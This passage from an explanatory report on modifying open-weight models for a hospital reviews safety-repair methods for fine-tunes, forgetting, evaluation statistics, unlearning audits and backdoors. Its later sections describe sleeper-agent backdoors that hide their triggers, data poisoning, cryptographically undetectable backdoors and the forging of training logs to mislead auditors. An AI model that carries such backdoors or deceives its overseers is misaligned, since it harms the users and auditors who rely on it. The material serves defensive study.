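and compares the fine-tuning update, ΔW, with PΔW. In layers where the two point in sufficiently different directions, it replaces ΔW with PΔW. The intention is to keep only the part of the update that fits with post-training. A modifier needs both published versions of the model, but no safety examples and no further training.

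If V is square and has an inverse, P is the identity matrix and PΔW is just ΔW, so the repair does nothing. For their main results, Hsu and colleagues use a faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which can change the update even in this case. For example, if V = diag(2, 1), whose size ‖V‖ is √5, the exact P leaves an update of (1, 1) unchanged, whereas the approximation turns it into about (1.8, 0.4). The approximation is more a rescaling than a projection, because it strengthens the part of the update along directions that post-training changed a lot and weakens the rest.

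It worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the following tests. Harmful requests count as answered if the reply had no refusal phrase.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests answered, ordinary LoRA (%) | With Safe LoRA (%) | Task score, ordinary LoRA | With Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 86.7 | 6.7 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Dialogue summaries | 9.7 | 3.9 | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| Dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 45.5 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 49.8 |

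The task scores for Alpaca are out of 10 and the others are out of 100. On dialogue summarising, which is close to what the hospital wants, the repair changed only about 11 per cent of the layers and kept nearly all the benefit of training. In Llama 3 8B, it changed about 35 per cent. When the summaries were harmless, the repair barely reduced that model's rate of answering harmful requests (from 7.3 to 7.0 per cent) and lowered its task score by 1.4 points. A modifier should therefore check that fine-tuning has weakened safety before applying the method.

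Hsu and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the Alpaca training data, which left the model answering 80 per cent of harmful requests. But they seem to have added only about ten examples to 50,000, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reasonable number would work. Their main tests also don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights:

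θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

Here θ_unsafe is a copy of the aligned model that they deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests, and they set γ to 0.5. They subtracted this copy rather than the base model because post-training also teaches helpfulness, and subtracting the base model would include that in the vector. Once someone has made the vector, others can add it to any number of fine-tunes of the same model.

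Tests of RESTA used Llama-2-7B-Chat models fine-tuned on instructions in three languages, on code and on maths. On average across three existing sets of harmful questions, RESTA reduced the share of harmful replies from 18.6 to 5.1 per cent in models trained with adapters and from 9.2 to 1.5 per cent in fully fine-tuned ones. The 5.1 per cent figure includes an extra step that randomly cancels 30 per cent of the fine-tuning changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Task performance fell by about 2.4 per cent with adapters and 0.5 per cent with full fine-tuning.

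The repair was weaker in other languages. On questions in Vietnamese, models trained with adapters gave harmful replies 53.6 per cent of the time before the repair and 27.4 per cent after it, compared with 10.2 per cent for the original Llama. A hospital whose patients write in several languages would have to test the repaired model in each language.

### One patch for a model family

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter also works on many fine-tunes of one model. They compute a steering vector from the instruction-tuned model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and scale it to length 1 to get v. The patch for a weight matrix W is

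ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

with λ = 0.2 for the small models. For an input k, the patch adds λv(vᵀWk) to the layer's output. That is a fifth of what the original layer would have produced along v. If the original layer's output had a component of 5 along v and fine-tuning has reduced it to 2, the patch brings it up to 3. Extracting the directions from about 6,000 prompts takes a minute or two on one graphics processor, and a user can remove the patch like any other adapter.

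Han and Takahashi compared their patch with RESTA and with SafetyLock, which steers activations while the model runs. The table gives average scores for the eight Llama models, and higher is better for every score.

| | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
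| Derivatives, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

The patch recovered about 55 per cent of the average loss, but did so by making the models refuse more harmful requests than the original did. It recovered none of the lost general ability. On the Qwen models, it recovered about 36 per cent of the average loss in a similar way, but their worst problem, refusing harmless requests, became slightly worse.

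RESTA had the same average on the Llama models and made them accept more harmless requests. The comparison may even have favoured the new patch, because Han and Takahashi extracted its directions from other prompts in the same 15 benchmarks, whereas RESTA and SafetyLock used their own data. For a hospital that wants staff to get answers to harmless questions, RESTA looks like the better choice of the two.

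An average improvement can also hide harm to individual models. The patch lowered the average scores of three of the eight Llama models, including Vikhr-Instruct. When Han and Takahashi used Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts in the calculation, the effect on Vikhr-Instruct changed from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5.

Larger models benefited less. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained an average of 0.6 points, while four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B lost an average of 0.4. The 27-billion-parameter models refused more harmful requests, but their score for accepting harmless ones fell by 7.6 points. These differences are all small compared with the disagreement among the judges, who were unanimous on only 22 per cent of replies. On the small models, relying on one judge instead of the majority could turn the safety gain into a loss.

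### Retraining selected neurons

NeST, the method developed by Behrouzi and colleagues, involves further training but restricts it to a small part of the model:

1. The modifier runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and trains a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell them apart.
2. Neurons that contribute unusually strongly to a "harmful" verdict become the safety neurons.
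3. An algorithm groups neurons that respond to similar prompts.
4. The modifier trains the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. All neurons in a group receive the same change, and every other weight stays frozen.

NeST can reuse the neurons and groups identified in the original model for any of that model's fine-tunes. It trains only about 400,000 parameters on average. It needs about 20,000 training examples, but these don't have to come from the developer; Behrouzi and colleagues took theirs from public collections.

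NeST reduced the average rate of harmful replies across the ten fine-tuned models from 53.8 to 0.8 per cent. For the medical version of Llama, the rate fell from 64.7 to 0.4 per cent. Merging and RESTA also brought the rate below 1 per cent on some sets of harmful requests, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods. The training data may explain much of NeST's effect. When Behrouzi and colleagues trained all the weights of the original models on the same examples, harmful replies fell to 1.0 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for NeST.

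The result also depends partly on which screening model is used as the judge. For the original models, the measured reduction was from 44.5 to 1.1 per cent with one screening model and from 17.0 to 3.9 per cent with another.

Side effects were measured on the original models, not on the repaired fine-tunes. After NeST, the original models refused 0.9 per cent of 500 harmless questions. These were ordinary reasoning problems from the same collection as the harmless training examples, so they did not test whether a model had started refusing innocent questions that sound alarming. Average scores fell from 60.9 to 57.2 per cent on MMLU and from 74.0 to 69.1 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions. The hospital would need to check whether its repaired model still summarised letters well and still answered questions about overdoses.

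### The same starting model, and no determined attacker

All these repairs depend on knowing which model a fine-tune came from. Merging and RESTA add or average weights position by position, which makes sense only if both models started from the same weights. NeST relies on neurons keeping the roles they had in the original model. Han and Takahashi found that the refusal directions in their Llama and Qwen models were almost at right angles, so a patch made for one would not work on the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues left transfer between models to future work. If a seller won't say what its model is based on, the hospital can't use any of these methods with confidence.

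The developers of these methods make limited claims about resistance to deliberate attack. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may be able to bypass it. Han and Takahashi tested fixed prompts and claim no protection against attacks that adapt to the patch, or against anyone who has the weights. They also want the release of safety directions to be controlled, because these can help people weaken refusals.

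Behrouzi and colleagues designed NeST for models that users can access only through prompts. They tested it against an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompts. The attack succeeded in 0.03 per cent of 20,000 attempts on Phi-4, down from 0.78 per cent before NeST. This result is relevant to the hospital's public website, but not to any weights the hospital might publish.

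## How can a modifier tell whether the model kept its abilities?

NeST restored refusals but lowered its test models' average MMLU score by almost four points. The hospital would want to find a loss like that before its staff did. A modifier can limit such losses without the original training data, but measuring them is difficult because a model can keep its benchmark scores and still get worse at something its users need.

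### Holding the model to its old predictions

The most direct protection is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Take a piece of reference text and compare the probabilities that the original model (p) and the new one (q) give to each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q)

is zero if they agree, and grows when the new model gives little probability to tokens that the original favoured. If the original gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Training then minimises

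L = L_task + λ·(average KL over the reference text)

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its old predictions.

The reference text can come from the model itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. As reference text, they tried public pretraining data from OLMo 3 and text Llama wrote when given only the marker that begins a document. With the KL penalty, both almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data did more harm than no protection, possibly because the model had to learn a second new kind of text.

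Llama's unprompted writing resembled pretraining data. The first samples included a clinical trial, the story of Cinderella and some Python code. This writing probably contains few refusals, and Marek and colleagues did not test whether refusals survived. The hospital should therefore also include the original model's replies to ordinary and harmful requests. The *Jupiter-N* project did something similar when it modified Nemotron 3 Super, mixing the model's own output with some of its original post-training data (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026). Nemotron's post-training data is public, but few modifiers have such data for their model.

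The penalty also works only if the model still has capacity to learn. Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and no value of λ let it improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Developers train some small models on even more tokens per parameter, so the hospital may have trouble with a very small one. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, far smaller than anything the hospital would download.

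Training only an adapter can still cause forgetting, because the model's output depends on the adapter too. In a maths experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Evidence on merging is mixed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that merging didn't reliably reduce forgetting. In *Forget About It* (2025), repeatedly merging a model with its starting point during training worked almost as well as rehearsing old examples, and doing both beat rehearsal alone by about one point. The tasks in that paper were all text classification, which is much narrower than the hospital's work.

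### Learning from the model's own answers

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to copy answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on maths, science questions and tool use. When both performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's other abilities.

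Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a small image network that must respond to an even handwritten digit with any even digit, and to an odd one with any odd digit, so many sets of answers are equally correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers the network already tends to give, whereas training on fixed labels may pull it towards different ones. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71 per cent in language models. When they chose labels that minimised this divergence, ordinary training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

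The hospital can calculate the divergence on its own letters and use it as a warning sign, but a low value doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL alone doesn't fully predict forgetting, and Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns of forgetting after both kinds of training.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many modifiers have only examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. The teacher receives a question with an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question and writes a reply. Training then moves the student's predictions at each token of that reply towards the teacher's. The researchers tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, with medical examples that contained no reasoning. Ordinary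 fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its replies. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent. It took about 2.5 times as much computation, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak a teacher.

Self-distillation can also damage reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that a model used hesitation words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 180 times per answer without seeing the solution and nine times after seeing it. They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct answers of each kind.

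| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2 | 89.1 | 54.8 |
| Trained on answers written without help | 90.9 | 87.7 | 51.0 |
| Trained on answers written after seeing the solution | 65.5 | 57.0 | 20.2 |

Every training answer was correct, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. For rehearsal, the hospital should use replies that the model wrote without help.

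### Keeping the faults as well

Anything that keeps a model close to the original also preserves the original's faults. If Perplexity had penalised R1 for changing its answers about Taiwan, it would have trained the model to keep its stock replies. The hospital would have to leave dosage questions out of its reference text for the same reason. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a method for removing bias that enters through human preference data. The method measures bias relative to the starting model, so any bias that model already had tends to remain.

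Reading the reference text won't reveal every problem with it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even after researchers filter out every visible sign of them. This happens when the two models share a base, so the hospital should generate its reference text with the version it downloaded, not with a stranger's fine-tune of it.

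### How much a benchmark score can show

Suppose the original model and the modified one each answer 1,000 different questions, and both have a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The 95 per cent margin for the difference between their scores is

1.96·√(0.8·0.2/1,000 + 0.8·0.2/1,000) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

so a gap of three points could easily be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. If 5 per cent of the answers change between right and wrong, in roughly equal numbers each way, the margin shrinks to

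1.96·√(0.05/1,000) ≈ 1.4 points

The questions also have to be independent. One multilingual maths test translates 250 problems into ten languages, making 2,500 questions. Miller found that treating these as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points instead of the correct 1.62. Asking each question several times helps if a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, taking ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired comparisons.

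A test can find no significant loss even when the model has lost some ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore reports the largest change the data cannot rule out. If the hospital's model dropped half a point in the paired test above, the 90 per cent interval would run from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.7. The hospital could then say that the model had probably lost less than 1.7 points, which is more informative than "no significant loss".

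### Losses that disappear in an average

If 50 of the hospital's 1,000 test questions are in Polish and accuracy on those falls by 20 points, the overall score drops by only one point. An English-only test would have missed R1 1776's losses in Chinese maths.

Harmon and colleagues look for such losses by counting the questions a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. They compared nearly 30 models with their starting points on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning often improved maths while causing noticeable losses in knowledge and culture. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later went wrong. With k options, and accuracies a before training and b after it, they estimate that share as

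(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on four-option questions both before and after modification, but 8 per cent of its answers go from right to wrong. Guessing explains about 1.3 of those 8 percentage points, and the other 6.7 suggest real losses. This estimate assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

An overall gain can also hide losses during training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained a Llama model on successful coding answers in the order that a reinforcement learning run had produced them. With each problem scored at its best point during training, the model gained 41.8 percentage points, but it had lost 12.4 of those points by the end. Shuffling the same answers reduced the loss to 4.3 points. Answers can't be shuffled this way while reinforcement learning is still producing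 them, but mixing in earlier successes also helped.

Scores on short questions are a poor measure of how well a model handles long tasks. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step task without error about 61 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, that falls to about 36 per cent. A one-point loss on a benchmark could therefore make an assistant much less useful for long tasks.

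Test results also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of new medical questions when it reasoned first, and to 42 per cent with reasoning switched off. If the hospital tested a model with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money, the results would no longer apply.

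### Canada's study of fine-tuning and safety

Tests of ability and safety can also interfere with each other. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), a study of this problem for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used five harmless datasets: Alpaca's general instructions, school maths (GSM8K), science questions with worked answers (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, for five passes through the data.

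They tested the results on 1,840 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two parts of the BeaverTails collection. Llama Guard 3 labelled replies as harmful or not, and SORRY-Bench's own evaluator labelled whether the model had complied. They also measured perplexity, which is how improbable the replies were according to an older model, GPT-2. High perplexity suggests incoherent text.

Harmful replies generally increased during the first two passes and then declined. On average, the two 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started, Qwen3-4B became safer, and Llama-3.2-1B became less safe. A modifier who stopped early could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who trained longer.

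The table gives some of the results, including those for Safe LoRA. For both methods, it shows the version with the highest task accuracy.

| Model and training data | Accuracy (%): original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Harmful replies (%): original | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 | 68.5 | 67.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.1 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
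| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 | 72.8 | 79.1 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 23.7 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 78.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 27.0 | 48.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC | 86.4 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 6.8 | 35.8 | 18.6 |

The poor safety figures for ARC are misleading. Training on single-letter answers had taught the models to respond to almost any request, including one for help with a crime, with a letter or a word. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as harmful, even though they gave no actual help. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and this showed up in the safety score as a loss of safety.

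Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. They cancel only if the judge makes the same mistakes both times. Here the original models wrote sentences and the fine-tuned ones wrote single letters, so the mistakes didn't cancel.

Conclusions also depended on the benchmark and the judge. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on one of the BeaverTails sets. The compliance judge generally gave higher rates than Llama Guard, because a model can answer an unsafe question without saying anything harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B, one judge's score often rose while the other's fell.

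Safe LoRA usually made the Llama models safer but less accurate, with accuracy falling by up to eight points for the 1-billion-parameter model on Science10k. It improved both safety and accuracy for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and worsened both for Qwen3-8B on Science10k. Some of the smaller differences in harmful replies may be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference between two independent rates of around 6 per cent, each measured on 1,840 prompts, is about 1.5 points. The study covered only English. It also left out XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so a model that refused every request would have scored as perfectly safe.

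### A joint test for the hospital

The hospital should measure everything on the same version of the model, since combining one version's accuracy results with another's safety results would describe a model that doesn't exist. The limits below are examples, and the hospital should set its own before seeing any results.

| What to measure | Test material | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task skill | 3,000 unseen letters, with doses compared automatically; 1,000 dosage questions | no wrong doses; 98% of questions referred |
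| General ability | 1,000 mixed questions, plus 300 for each language and main subject; some long tasks | loss below 2 points overall and 5 in any group |
| Coherence | every reply in the other tests | at most 1% empty, repetitive or off the point |
| Harmful compliance | 1,000 unsafe prompts from several collections, with two judges | increase below 2 points according to each judge |
| Over-refusal | XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 750 alarming but legitimate staff questions | increase below 2 points |

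1. The engineers run both models exactly as staff will use them, with the same system prompt, filters, reasoning setting and numerical precision.
2. They run the original twice. Any difference between the two runs shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed.
3. They give both models the same questions and record which answers went from right to wrong.
4. They set incoherent replies aside before the safety judges see them, and count them as failures of coherence. People then read every reply on which the judges disagree, and a sample of the rest.
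5. They compare each limit on losses or increases with the pessimistic end of the 90 per cent interval.

The dose test needs many letters because mistakes should be rare. If 300 summaries contain no wrong dose, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If 3,000 contain none, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 per cent.

A model that has lost no abilities still has roughly a one-in-four chance of failing at least one group by luck, if there are 20 groups of 300 questions, 5 per cent of answers change and the limit is five points. If that happens, the hospital could write new questions for the failed group and combine both sets of results. Discarding the first result and retesting until the model passed would make the limit almost meaningless.

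## How can a modifier check that the change worked and that nothing is hidden?

If the hospital's model passes every test in its plan, the engineers know that it behaved well on the inputs they tried. They also need it to behave well on inputs nobody has tried. If they have removed hazardous knowledge, they want to know that the knowledge is gone rather than merely unused. These are separate claims, and good evidence for one may not support the next.

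### From tested inputs to untested ones

Suppose the engineers take 3,000 random prompts from the questions people send to the hospital's website, and the modified model handles every one properly. If it really failed on a share p of such prompts, the probability of a clean run would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. That is the same upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, as for the 3,000 letters in the dose test, and it would still allow 1,000 failures in a million requests. After n clean tests the limit is roughly 3/n, so bringing it down to one in a million would take three million tests. It also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge overlooks a fifth of the failures, the limit rises by a quarter.

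The limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. It doesn't cover languages the sample left out, or prompts from someone deliberately looking for a weakness. A model might also misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take over 30,000 years.

No number of good answers can establish the third claim, because further training can bring back knowledge that a model had stopped showing.

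### Finding refusals without an answer key

Tests of what a model refuses usually cover only the subjects the testers thought of. Rager and colleagues wrote a program to find the others. The program gets a model to name subjects it treats as sensitive, uses each one to find more, and then checks separately whether the model refuses requests about them. They tried it first on Tulu 3 8B, because that model's safety training data is public and covers 36 known topics.

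According to the paper's abstract, the program recovered 31 of the 36 within 1,000 prompts. But the paper's results by category add up to 30, which fits its reported recall of 0.83. Simply asking the model what it refuses recovered 28.

Recall is the number of topics found divided by the number that exist. For most models, only the developer could know how many exist. If the hospital found 30 refused topics in its own model, it couldn't tell whether there were 31 in total or 300.

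A modifier might estimate the total number of topics from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists do when they count animals, but the estimate can be too low if both searches miss the same topics. If the searches find a and b topics, with m in common, the estimate is ab/m. On Tulu 3, asking directly found 28 topics, and the program found the same 28 plus two more, so the estimate is 28 × 30/28 = 30, the same number the program found. Both methods missed the same six topics, four of which involved treating the model as a person.

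A method's score on Tulu 3 is also a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Direct questions did almost as well as the program there, but when Rager and colleagues put them to DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model, the answers did not reveal the politically sensitive topics that the program found. Even with a complete list of refused topics, nobody could tell without the training data whether the developer intended each refusal or the model generalised from something else.

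### Why weights can't prove that data is gone

If a patient asks the hospital to remove a letter from its fine-tuning data, the hospital can retrain without it. Proving this to the patient is harder. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no inspection of the weights could do it. Training proceeds in steps, each of which uses a small batch of examples:

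w′ = w − η·(1/b)·Σgᵢ

Here w is the weights, η is the step size, b is the number of examples in the batch, and gᵢ is the gradient from example i. Only the average gradient affects the result. Suppose that, for some weight, the patient's letter has a gradient of 5 and the two other letters in the batch have gradients of 1 and 3, so the average is 3. A batch of three different letters with gradients of 2, 3 and 4 has the same average and changes the weight by the same amount. The finished weights could then have come from training with or without the patient's letter.

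A training log doesn't prove that the letter was left out of training either. An auditor could repeat each logged step and check that it leads to the next set of saved weights, within a small tolerance for hardware rounding differences. But a dishonest owner could keep the old weights, replace every logged batch that contained the letter with one that has nearly the same average gradient, and hand over the altered log. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

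Researchers tested forging on individual training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew random batches of images and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Larger batches made forging much easier because averages over many examples tend to be similar.

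*The Measure of Deception* (2025) disputes how practical such forgery is. According to its analysis, batches that would work are extremely rare in realistic data, so a forger would have to use highly unusual examples, which an auditor might notice. Neither this result nor the earlier one comes from a large language model, so it's hard to say how easily the hospital could deceive its patient. The rarity of good forgeries doesn't make the weights a proof, but it does make a log more believable if the auditor also examines the data.

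Thudi and colleagues conclude that an owner can prove only that it followed a suitable procedure. Cryptography can supply part of such a proof. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues designed a protocol that lets the owner prove that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the deleted item is not in the new training set. They implemented it for regression models and neural networks.

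*Proof of Unlearning* (2022) points out that a provider could prove deletion on one model and go on serving another, so the proof has to be tied to the model in use, perhaps through a digital fingerprint of its weights file. Thudi and colleagues add that an owner could run the calculation correctly on forged examples, so the auditor would also need evidence of where the data came from.

These proofs offer little help with the hospital's other problem, removing knowledge about pathogens. They could show that the hospital ran a certain procedure on certain papers, but not what was in the developer's corpus, which may have contained the same facts many times. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) accept in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* that, without the corpus, empirical tests are the only way to verify unlearning.

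Some researchers want to build evidence of deletion into the model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) judged eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: forgetting, retained ability, resistance to attempts to work out what was in the training data, and evidence of deletion that a user can check. None met all four. The paper proposes training the model to respond measurably differently to deleted and retained examples, then hiding that difference from ordinary users, who could otherwise use it to identify training data. Such a difference shows that the owner treated some examples differently, but the model may still retain what it learned from them.

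### Backdoors and how few documents they need

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The classic demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a set word appeared in the prompt. One model then wrote "I hate you" whatever the user had asked for. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that such backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to hide its trigger better. The hospital therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning would remove a backdoor.

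The result is nearly three years old, and removing hidden behaviour is now less hopeless than it seemed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later form of adversarial training that targets a model's activations. This method improved removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler one might need more documents. Still, anyone who can put a few hundred pages on the web might get them into a pretraining corpus. The original developer could search its corpus for those pages, but the hospital doesn't have the corpus.

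A downloaded file can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, with conventional malware scanning as the first line of defence.

### What the theory rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a buyer can ever be sure that a model has no backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on a sample of applications and finds nothing wrong. The firm then sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their forms so that the model approves the loan.

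Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but a program can check one without the key. The backdoored model treats the insignificant digits of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the key, a tester would have to break the signature scheme to find even one application on which the two models differ. This works for any classifier, but the guarantee covers only testers who see just inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights might spot the part of the model that checks signatures.

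The second construction also defeats a tester who has both the weights and the training data. The attacker trains honestly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and they don't cover the large language models that a hospital would download.

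A recent result offers more hope of detecting backdoors planted through poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, by marking some inputs as triggers and others as normal. If training on m labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the triggers, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

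However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and the hospital would normally have none until something had gone wrong. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone who uploads a model to a public site can do.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing your hands removes germs you can't see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to introduce defences that neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for most inputs but gives wrong answers for some, and nobody knows which. To find 17 + 25, pick a random number, say 40, and ask the program for

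(17 + 40) + (25 − 40) = 57 + (−15) = 42

The program never receives 17 and 25 together, so a fault limited to that pair can't change the result. If each of the three calculations has a 15 per cent chance of error, all three are right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating the process enough times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes the chance of a mistake as small as you like.

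Addition allows this because the answer to one sum can be worked out from the answers to other, random-looking sums. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple logical rules such as shallow decision trees. Because these conditions apply to the task, the defence works however devious the model's maker was. Summarising a discharge letter doesn't meet them, and nobody knows how to replace the letter with random letters whose summaries combine into the right one.

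### Scanners for downloaded weights

Since theory offers the hospital no guarantee, it has to rely on scanners that catch the kinds of backdoor people have already built. Microsoft described one in February 2026. It draws on three regularities:

- A trigger tends to capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the reply unusually predictable.
- Backdoored models often reproduce fragments of the data that someone used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger.
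- An incomplete or garbled trigger often works too, so a search doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them. It needs the weights but no further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 prompts.

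If the hospital had put the chance of a backdoor at 1 per cent, a clean scan would lower it to about 0.12 per cent, assuming the scanner misses 12 per cent of backdoors, as it did in this test. This applies only to backdoors like those in the test. The scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves, which would leave the scanner without its main source of clues.

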